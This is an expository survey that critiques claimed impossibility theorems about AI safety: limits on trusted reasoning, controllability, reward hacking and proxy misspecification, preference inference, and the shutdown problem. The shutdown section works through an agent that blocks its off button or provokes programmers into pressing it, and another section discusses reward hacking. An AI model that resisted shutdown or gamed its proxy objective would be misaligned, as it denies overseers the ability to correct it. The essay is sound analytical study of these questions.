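A few papers claim that no AI system capable enough to be worth building can be safe. If a theorem proved this, builders couldn't avoid the problem by choosing a different capable system. Readers can check whether each paper's theorem covers all capable systems or only the surrounding text does.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

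Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and they use these definitions:

- Accurate: every answer the system gives is correct, however often it abstains.
- Trusted: some group of people assume that the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, test results or anything else.
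- Human-level: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves that problem with a probability above zero.

The main task Panigrahy and Sharan consider is judging whether a program stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that always finishes, and let G be a program that runs A to judge whether G always stops. If A outputs "yes", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. A "yes" would be wrong, so an accurate A never outputs it, and G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G stops, but an accurate A can never output "yes". Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that may run forever or make random choices, and to planning and finding paths through a graph.

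This is the halting proof with the AI system as the decider. For every accurate and trusted system, there is a problem that a human can solve and the system cannot (∀ system ∃ problem). Since "human-level" requires solving every problem that a human can solve, one failure disqualifies a system. The theorem therefore covers all systems, as a no-safe-system result must, but only because its standard for capability is so strict.

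The human in the proof has an extra premise, that A is accurate, rather than better reasoning than the system. A could itself report that G stops if A is accurate. Suppose one sound formal theory contains every proof humans can give. A program could pick a length limit at random, check every possible proof up to that length, and abstain if it found no answer. This program would be accurate and, by the definition above, human-level. But if people assumed that it was accurate, they would have a premise that the theory cannot prove, and could use it to solve a problem the program cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan accordingly distinguish their result from the older argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human insight exceeds any machine's.

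An earlier version of the paper was titled *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* and called a system "safe" if it never made a false claim. The old word remains in one proof, which describes a badly calibrated system as not "calibration safe". The new wording drops a substantial claim about safety, since a system that gives only correct answers can still give correct instructions for making a poison, and a weather forecaster can be wrong every week without harming anybody. "Human-level reasoning" is also more modest than "artificial general intelligence", although the definition still requires success on every problem.

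The paper does have a theorem about harm, in which A must judge whether other programs ever enter a harmful state. The theorem assumes that A itself never enters one, and shows that such an AI will fail to recognise some harmless program as harmless. This result therefore cannot show that capable AI is harmful.

### If "human-level" means most problems

For any finite list of problems that humans have solved with proofs, a table that gives those answers and abstains on everything else solves the whole list. The table is accurate, and people can trust it after checking each entry. This does not contradict the theorem, because the program that defeats the table has to contain the table, so it is longer than any problem on the list.

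A table can't solve new problems, but a program that searches for proofs in a theory people already accept can find answers that nobody put into it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that self-reference is not far-fetched because programs may often consult general-purpose AI systems. But the failure occurs only if the program also asks the AI about itself and then does the opposite of what the AI predicts.

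A version of the theorem with a time limit also applies to finite problems, by much the same argument as Pérez-Acle's. If the question is whether a self-referential program stops within a million steps, an accurate AI must abstain unless the AI itself runs for almost a million steps. A person who trusts the AI, however, can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time.

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If the system outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that queries the system many times, estimates p and does the opposite of the system's usual answer. This program halts with probability at least 0.99, but a calibrated system can never output "halts" for it. The paper concludes that the system must always abstain, but its definition would let the system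 wrongly output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. Calibration normally means something weaker, for example that it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. That is an average over many cases, so one program would barely affect it.

| Change to one assumption | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system may miss some problems that humans can solve | Possible | A table of checked answers covers any finite list, and a proof search covers more. |
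| The system may give wrong answers | Possible, but degenerate | Random guessing solves every yes-or-no problem with a probability above zero. |
| Nobody assumes that the system is accurate | Possible, if all human proofs fit one sound theory | The proof search with a random length limit is accurate and human-level. |
| Developers add the missing answer to a new version | Still impossible | Another program defeats the new version. |
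| The system only has to be calibrated on each program | Still impossible | A program can estimate the system's usual answer and do the opposite. |

### Yampolskiy's argument about control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!"

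| Type of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | No system can obey the order "Disobey!" |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place | It compromises between explicit and delegated control and guarantees neither safety nor control. |
| Aligned | Drives to a rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | The same |
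| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do the passenger good | The AI is in control, and its values differ from ours. |

Only the first argument resembles a proof. A system given the order "Disobey!" disobeys if it follows the order and disobeys if it doesn't. With its quantifiers written out, the argument claims that for every system that accepts arbitrary orders, there is some order the system cannot carry out. This doesn't depend on how intelligent or dangerous the system is. A car whose only commands are "stop", "slow down" and "go" avoids the paradox, and a system with a larger vocabulary can reply that an order makes no sense. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from orders that are merely impossible, such as drawing a four-sided triangle. But a system that can't obey either order can still stop reliably whenever someone says "stop".

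Yampolskiy's case against delegated control concerns a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had grown further together. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us, so the AI would be serving somebody else. This is a serious objection to that proposal, but he extends it to all advisers by arguing that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. A ship's navigator may want exactly what the captain wants and still be useful because they know the way.

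Yampolskiy says only that the two intermediate types lie between the extremes. That does not rule them out, because a property can fail at both extremes and hold in between, as bathwater can be too cold or too hot but comfortable at temperatures in between. He also accepts that a system at some balance point could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, but elsewhere says that partial safety does not exist where human survival is at stake. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), describes its content as "arguments as well as supporting evidence".

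Much of that evidence consists of impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, a system is controllable if a signal can move it through its whole range of configurations. A lift may fail this test because it cannot leave its shaft, which is also what makes it safe. Yampolskiy also quotes the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby on regulators that respond to errors, such as thermostats. These can't be perfect, because a perfect one would have no errors to respond to, but a thermostat can still keep a room within a degree of the right temperature.

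He also quotes a "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution. One proof supposes that an attacker takes an advanced AI that has been proved safe, removes its safeguards and distributes the altered copy. This is a real danger, but the proof assumes that a safe advanced AI exists, and the conclusion is only that some of the world's AI systems will be unsafe.

### Which results in the survey are theorems

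Yampolskiy's survey with Mario Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI*, is more cautious. It lists more than 40 results and marks whether each has a proof. The list includes Arrow's theorem and Rice's theorem, but also Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, which the survey marks as unproved. These are some of the entries closest to control:

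| Result | Mark in the survey | What it rules out, if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability of dynamical systems | Proved | Steering certain systems into every possible state |
| Uncontainability | Proved | Recognising harm in advance for every program |
| Uncontrollability of AI | Proved without full rigour, "under degenerate conditions" | Literal obedience to every order |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Proved without full rigour, with the definition of "superhuman" in question | Predicting every action precisely |
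| Unexplainability | Not proved | Explanations that are complete proofs and that people can understand |
| Uninterruptibility | Not proved in general | Switching an agent off, under certain conditions |

The survey defines control as the ability to influence a system to reach the states one wants. This is a much weaker requirement than steering it into every state or having it obey every order. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that the proof of uncontrollability covers only explicit control, and that it would apply equally to control over humans and even to self-control. They think this suggests that the concept needs more work. They also note that the argument about prediction still allows forecasts that are imperfect but good enough.

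Adding requirements to a definition of control makes it easier to prove that control is impossible. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. But a system can follow a rule without being fully predictable. For example, a machine that shuffles and deals cards never deals a card that is not in the pack, even though the order of the cards is unpredictable.

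The survey concludes that nobody can ever prove a system safe with complete certainty, though probabilistic guarantees are attainable. One reason it gives is the limits of deduction, but these do not support so general a conclusion, because they leave many particular programs with provable properties. Its other, better reason is that a proof about a machine in the physical world relies on a description of that world, and the description may be wrong.

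### The Alignment Trap

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* draws a much broader conclusion, that no AI can ever qualify as a safety-critical system in the engineering sense. Yao calls the set of AIs that qualify "necessarily the empty set". The paper assumes that capable systems can fit any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that safety means never causing a catastrophe on any input. It also assumes that risk never falls as error rises, and that society tolerates less error as systems become more powerful. From this last assumption, it derives that the tolerated error approaches zero as capability grows without limit. For any particular system, however, the tolerated error is still above zero.

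The informal argument that no capable AI can be safe is that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, while safety engineering requires a list of everything that can go wrong, so no learned system can qualify as safe. But people can state a limit on harm even when they cannot list the rules for doing a task well. For example, an engineer can limit the force with which an automatic cat flap closes without being able to write down how to recognise a cat. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but they also used their solver to prove several properties of prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The informal argument is more persuasive for instructions such as "avoid manipulating people", which nobody has fully specified.

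The paper's geometric theorem is that the safe settings of a ReLU network have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible settings. The proof uses a safety margin that changes continuously with the settings, and a network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. This continuity contradicts the conclusion. If a network's margin is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, then all networks with sufficiently similar settings are also safe, and those settings fill some volume. The mistake in the proof is the claim that a small change can always push the margin below ε, because a small enough change can't lower it from 0.5 to below 0.1.

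An experiment in the paper also fits badly with this theorem, although Yao presents the result as support. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold, whereas random sampling would almost never hit a set of measure zero even once. The experiment does not directly refute the theorem, because it used simpler policies and a different definition of safety.

The next step, that training will never reach so thin a set, would not follow even if the safe set had no volume. A marble rolls to the lowest point of a bowl, which has no area, because the slope leads there, and training likewise moves a network in a chosen direction. Another theorem assumes that exactly one of the 65,536 yes-or-no functions on 16 inputs is safe. If safety instead forbade one answer on one dangerous input, half of them would be safe.

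Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats all of them. This would be a hard-instance result, but the trivial technique of replacing the policy with a known safe one refutes it. The proof assumes that a known safe policy exists. Replacing the policy may destroy all capability, but the theorem sets no condition on capability.

The computational part is a worst-case hardness result like those for neural networks, and Yao applies it to an error tolerance of one in a billion. However, for inputs of m bits, the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m. This limit is just under one in a billion for 30 bits and about 5 × 10^−91 for 300 bits, so the larger the input space, the further the practical requirement is from the tolerances the theorem covers. About three billion independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below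 one in a billion, provided that the tests resemble actual use. Running that many tests is expensive, but the number needed does not grow with the size of the system.

### Catastrophes that are not disasters

Yao's second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), argues that any useful universal approximator must contain catastrophic failures almost everywhere, and that this leaves "no computational escape routes". A family of neural networks is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function on a bounded region and any desired accuracy, some network in the family approximates the function to that accuracy.

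A "catastrophe" here is a large change in output after a small change in input, whether or not it does any harm. An emergency switch that shuts down a reactor at exactly 400 degrees is catastrophic in this sense, and so is any correct pass-or-fail test near the pass mark.

The paper concludes in its main theorem that every useful network in a family is unstable (∀) because some network in the family can approximate a wildly unstable function (∃). But the existence of one unstable network doesn't show that every useful one is unstable. The same family also contains a network that outputs zero for every input, and that network is stable.

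Yao also relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney to argue that almost all smooth functions have catastrophic points everywhere. But Whitney showed that for typical smooth maps from one plane to another, the singular points form curves where the map folds, with isolated cusps. These points do not fill the plane, and the map is continuous at them.

For ReLU networks, the paper treats the boundaries where units switch on or off as catastrophes and concludes that bigger networks have more of them. But at such a boundary only the slope of the output changes, and the output itself does not jump. Also, replacing each unit with 1,000 copies that each contribute a thousandth as much produces a network with 1,000 times as many units and exactly the same output for every input. A network's stability therefore cannot be calculated from its size alone.

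In one example, the paper's formula puts the largest safe complexity at 0.000028 units, which would make even a single unit unsafe. The formula also implies that smaller disturbances cause more catastrophes, although a larger disturbance can cause any failure that a tiny one can.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network err, are better evidence. They show that existing networks can be fragile. Yao infers that real tasks must be unstable, and that any network that learns them must be too. But an altered picture of a cat counts as an adversarial example only because the right answer is still "cat". The task is therefore stable at the point where the network fails, which leaves open whether a better network could do the task without this fault. Yao grants that networks are useful in practice and that ordinary inputs rarely trigger such failures.

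The claim that no escape exists depends on the idea that any system able to check, explain or repair a universal approximator must also be one, and therefore unsafe. Small, fixed proof checkers are again a counterexample. Even if a checker had to be a universal approximator, its abrupt changes could all be in the right places.

Yao also describes an "Impossibility Sandwich", in which the least complexity a system needs to be useful exceeds the most it can have and still be safe. If both bounds held for all systems, no useful system would be safe. The lower bound is plausible, since a hard task requires a network that can store a lot of information, but the upper bound comes from the faulty formula.

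### What restrictions might cost

There is a serious case for pessimism that doesn't depend on any of these proofs. Almost every way out restricts something, such as the programs a verifier must handle, the outputs a filter may release or the orders a machine accepts. But people want advanced AI largely for work that nobody can specify in advance, such as scientific research or running an organisation. If a system must be general to be useful for such work, a restriction strong enough to make it verifiable may exclude every system people want. There is a precedent in social choice theory, where Arrow's impossibility result usually still held when economists restricted the preferences it covers to selfish ones over several private goods.

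Yampolskiy and Yao both make versions of this argument. Yampolskiy expects control to decline as capability and autonomy rise, so people can keep some control only by giving up some capability. *The Alignment Trap* lists limiting capability as one of three options, along with accepting the risk and finding new approaches to safety. Yao adds that rare failures may not stay rare in a capable system, because a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will also find unusual ones. Speed makes this worse, since a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second with an error rate of one in a billion will fail about every 12 days.

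The proof of Rice's theorem in the appendix of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* rules out only a general method, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Safety-Generality Tension". A theorem that established the pessimists' claim would need roughly this form: for every system S that scores at least u on a stated range of tasks, no evidence of kind E that people could obtain using at most k units of resources shows that S meets safety requirement φ.

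Each term has to be realistic. The score must reflect how well a system does the work people want. If it required success on every conceivable problem, Panigrahy and Sharan's self-referential program would be enough to prove the theorem. The requirement φ must describe harm, and at least some useless system must be able to meet it, since otherwise we would learn nothing about capability from the theorem. The evidence must include proofs about a system's code as well as test results.

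The theorem would also have to account for output filters like the one Melo and colleagues propose, which can make a capable system of unknown safety meet any requirement that concerns only its released outputs. It would have to show that every sound filter lowers the score below u, which amounts to a lower bound on how much the score must fall to ensure safety. None of these papers proves such a bound.

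In mathematics, requiring an AI's output to be checked seems to limit its usefulness very little. A proof checker can verify a formal proof regardless of who or what found it, so the system that searches for proofs can be as general and opaque as its builders like. Nobody has a comparable checker for advising a government or managing a company, and it is unknown whether one could exist without making the system useless.

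## Claims that a stated or learned objective must go wrong

When nobody can write a program to check a task, developers usually train an AI system to raise a score that stands in for what they want. The score may come from a formula or from a model fitted to people's ratings. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from bugs that a system exploits in its training environment. The theorems in this section are about the score itself, and some people read them as proof that every objective must eventually go wrong.

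### Unhackable proxies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy's value is the total reward it earns on average. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward function the system trains on. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call the proxy and the true reward hackable, for a given set of policies, if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and switching policies within the set can't raise the proxy value while lowering the true value.

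Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

The main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions rank the policies differently, they rank some two policies in opposite orders (∀ environment ∀ pair of rewards ∃ two policies). The theorem excludes reward functions that value all policies equally.

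A single choice among three actions is enough to show why:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the system has to pick a single action, following the proxy always leads to the right choice, because both rows rank a first, b second and c last. If it can also randomize between actions, the relative sizes of the gaps between the values matter too, and the proxy gets these wrong. Moving from b to an even mix of a and c raises the average proxy from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.5.

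Each policy in this example is a point in a triangle with a, b and c at the corners, and each reward function rises steadily in one direction across the triangle. If the two directions differ, some move raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. That move can be arbitrarily short, so even a tiny disc inside the triangle contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

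A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, such as the true reward doubled, is unhackable. The paper's abstract leaves out this exception and states that, over all policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the claim without mentioning the set of policies. It concludes that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy, but the cleaning robot is a counterexample.

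### Restricting the set of policies

The domain here is the set of policies that the proxy has to rank safely. Skalse and colleagues restricted it to policies that score close to the best possible, since good training should avoid the rest. The impossibility still holds under that restriction, and also if the system must be nearly deterministic, for example by giving one action a probability of at least 99%. In the three-action example, moving from b to a policy of 99% b, 0.5% a and 0.5% c raises the proxy by 0.005 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. As with restrictions on voters' preferences, a smaller domain doesn't remove the impossibility if it keeps the variety that the proof uses.

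Requiring full determinism does help, because a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues published a proof that every finite set of policies and every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. In the example, a proxy of 3 for a and 0 for both b and c qualifies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rules out some sets, including those with only two policies. Two are too few because a proxy can only rank them the right way, the wrong way or as equal.

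The positive theorem establishes that every true reward has some unhackable proxy (∀ true reward ∃ proxy), but a particular proxy may still be hackable. For example, the cleaning robot's attic-only proxy is hackable even though all the robot's policies are deterministic.

Computers store probabilities to a limited number of digits, so strictly speaking every real system has finitely many policies. This is little comfort. If the proxy gives 3 to a and 0 to c, the values it can give b without ever misleading depend on how finely the system can mix actions:

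| Mixes the system can use | Safe proxy values for b |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 3 |
| Steps of 50% | 1.5 to 3 |
| Steps of 1% | About 1.99 to 2.01 |
| Any | Exactly 2 |

Some infinite sets of policies contain no disc, however small. Skalse and colleagues give one such set that allows a useful unhackable proxy and one that does not, but no general rule is known for telling which sets allow one.

### From hackable to harmful

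A hackable proxy need not lead to a bad result. In the three-action example, a system that fully maximises the proxy always picks action a, which is also best by the true reward. The definition also counts cases in which an excellent policy scores badly on the proxy, even if training is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", yet they write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion would need a further premise about which policies training reaches and how much true reward those policies lose.

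For a single choice, if the proxy is within d of the true reward for every action, a change that raises the proxy cannot lower the true reward by as much as 2d. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that in many realistic cases the proxy is very far from the true reward in certain states. It also finds unhackability too strict, and proposes counting a result as hacking only if the true reward falls below a threshold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of relying on one.

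Another option is to limit how hard the system optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers families of policies in which one number sets the strength of optimisation. Under fairly general conditions, as that number grows, the true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows for a true reward that keeps rising. If the true reward peaks, a developer can stop there, but finding the peak requires some measurement of the true reward.

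*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shrinks the domain to two policies, a reference policy and the one that scores highest on the repaired proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable on this pair. This can still be useful, because a developer often mainly wants to know whether the new policy is worse than the old one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the negative theorem from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. A world model is a system's model of how its actions change the world, and a wrong one can also rank two policies in the wrong order. The paper reports that there is no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies. But its counterexample is a set of three policies that every world model ranks in the same order, so a wrong model cannot misorder them.

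Its more practical result ignores small losses. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point. If the system looks no more than about 11 steps ahead, one policy cannot beat another by more than 1 unit of reward in the model and lose to it by more than 1 in reality. With a model 100 times as accurate, this holds for up to about 101 steps.

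### Inferring what a person wants

A developer could have a system infer its objective from what people do instead of writing the objective down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone is not enough to infer what people want, even for one person whose behaviour in every situation is known. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

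Their first theorem is that for every behaviour and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour (∀ behaviour ∀ reward ∃ planner). The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. For example, someone who always takes an apple over a pear may prefer apples and choose well, prefer pears and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and take apples by rote. All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it cannot show which is correct.

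An assistant that tries to help this person could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function that fits all the observations and under which the policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have. The theorem applies only to methods that use behaviour alone.

### Whether simplicity selects the right explanation

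Scientists have a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data. They often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in two steps that the principle doesn't help here.

The first step is a proof that, in any programming language where a few basic operations are short, degenerate explanations of behaviour are almost as short as any explanation can be. One such explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. These explanations are short because a program can build them from the behaviour itself with very little extra code. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds little code, so "likes apples and chooses well" is about as simple as "hates apples and chooses badly".

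The second step is a conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this explanation has to describe human biases in detail. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

Critics have replied that this argument proves too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and this also allows a degenerate explanation: an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics. Because a person's behaviour is complicated, the reasonable explanation may be very long and still be the shortest way to produce it. The degenerate explanations, which start from the behaviour and add something, would then be slightly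 longer.

A slight difference in program length could be enough to strongly favor one explanation over another. A standard formal version of Occam's razor halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann treat explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, and that constant could be ten bits or more.

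The critics haven't shown that the reasonable explanation is the shortest, either. A brain may not contain a separate reward and planner, so the shortest program for human behaviour might not be divided that way. Explanations of behaviour also serve a different purpose from those in physics. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* says that people look for preferences in order to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better. An explanation with the reward reversed predicts behaviour perfectly but would lead an assistant to do the opposite of what the person wants. It is therefore unknown whether simplicity alone can select the right explanation, though the theorem still shows that behaviour alone cannot.

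### Assuming something about how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding normative assumptions as a way out. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. Economists who infer preferences from choices have a related problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour does not determine a unique combination of preferences and beliefs without further restrictions, such as the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities.

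Two other works show how much particular assumptions help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that a person is still learning to choose well, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes that a person chooses better options more often, according to a fixed formula.

| Assumption about the person | What their behaviour then reveals |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about what they want |
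| Their average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as they learn | Their preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing more |
| The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value | Their reward function, up to an adjustment that doesn't affect how they behave in that environment |

Under the last assumption, someone who takes the apple 73% of the time values it one unit more than the pear. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy giving every action some probability fits this assumption for some reward function. Behaviour therefore can't refute the assumption, and the reward function inferred under it may not reflect what the person wants. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes 73% of the time would count as preferring to smoke.

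Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has strong cards, staying in a poker hand against Bob, who is betting very confidently. She may want his money and trust her cards, or she may want to please him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If we could see that she calculated the odds from the cards, the first explanation would be more likely. We would still have to know which parts of her reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is difficult to determine in a human brain.

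### Objectives that leave something out

Even a developer who knows what people want may be unable to put all of it into an objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a user values. More of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system optimises a fixed proxy as far as possible, and that proxy includes only some of the attributes.

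Their main theorem assumes, roughly, that a world pushed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then for every utility level u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, there is a floor such that, if the attribute can fall below it, every way of fully optimising the proxy ends with utility at or below u (∀ utility level ∀ proxy ∀ omitted attribute ∃ floor). This is stronger than the theorem on hackable proxies, because it concerns the final result. But the floor depends on u, so utility can become arbitrarily low only if attributes can fall without limit.

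One of their examples is a content platform whose value to users is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement may pass through that state, but if the other two can fall to zero, it ends with a total of about 14.1. If they cannot fall below 4, it ends with about 19.7, well above the initial 16, even though its objective is still incomplete. Enforcing such a floor would require monitoring the omitted attributes, and designers may have omitted them because they are hard to measure.

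Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that keeps omitted attributes exactly constant. If the proxy values the included attributes correctly, every gain on the proxy is then a real gain. But no gain is possible in this example, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that another way out, letting the user replace the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals, is not enough by itself. Between checks, the system could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

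Interaction does guarantee improvement, at least for a while, if the system is also efficient and slow enough for the user to respond. An efficient system reduces omitted attributes only when this frees resources for attributes in its objective. The user has to select the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they take.

The system reaches the best state when the user can keep updating its objective and it holds the omitted attributes constant. In the platform example, the user first asks for revenue plus diversity, which brings both to 5 while the others stay fixed. The user then asks for engagement plus well-being, which brings those to 5 as well. Each objective mentions only two attributes, but together they cover all four. This requires the user to know at each stage which attributes matter most and least, and the system to let the user change its objective.

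### Proxies that mention everything

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim from five axioms that, whatever the training method, every optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates. This is a much milder failure than arbitrarily low utility, because an agent that neglects those qualities may still do useful work.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it includes every attribute. In the paper's simpler model, a proxy passes if it agrees with human values on all but a small share of the possible states. If people consider no state perfect and the test allows even one error, some proxy that passes will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst state.

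Their example is a railway junction with four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about only one setting, but the optimiser will choose that one. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists (∃ proxy), not that training would produce it. The theorem about omitted attributes is broader because it covers every proxy of the kind it describes (∀ proxy).

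Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of options instead of taking the top one. If the proxy is wrong about at most 0.1% of options, a random pick from the top 10% will be one of those at most 1% of the time. The method needs many options. At the junction, a random pick from the top two settings would cause a crash half the time.

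Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what they want. They prove this under stated conditions, and show that limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. They write that their results cover any objective from modern industrial AI development. But their model assumes that, apart from what the designer wants, the objective carries no information about the system's environment, so it does not cover a designer who watches the system at work and corrects the objective in response.

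## Claims that a goal-directed agent will interfere with its own shutdown

Developers who find a flaw in a system's objective can correct it only if the system lets them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and must ensure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so one that pursues a goal well may have a reason to resist shutdown. Several theorems make this worry precise. Unlike most arguments that advanced AI is uncontrollable, they list their conditions, so a reader can check each one for a way out.

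### The reward for shutting down

Soares and colleagues study a smaller task, the shutdown problem, in which an agent has an off button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to cause or prevent a press, make sure any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal objective. A simple design scores the agent on its normal objective if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does.

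Suppose the agent expects a normal score of 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability 50%. It could block the button, or provoke them so that they press it with probability 90%. Either action lowers its normal score by 1.

| Action | Expected score if the payoff is 6 | If it is 10 | If it is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Block the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
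| Provoke the programmers | 6.3 | 9.9 | 13.5 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 8 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove two general theorems of this kind about tricks that reduce the agent's utility. For every such trick that makes pressing less likely, there is a payoff below which the agent uses it, and for every such trick that makes pressing more likely, there is a payoff above which the agent uses it (∀ trick ∃ threshold). Neither theorem rules out the payoffs in between, but the gap narrows as the loss of utility shrinks. If the tricks reduce utility by only 0.1, the agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 9.8 and about 10.03.

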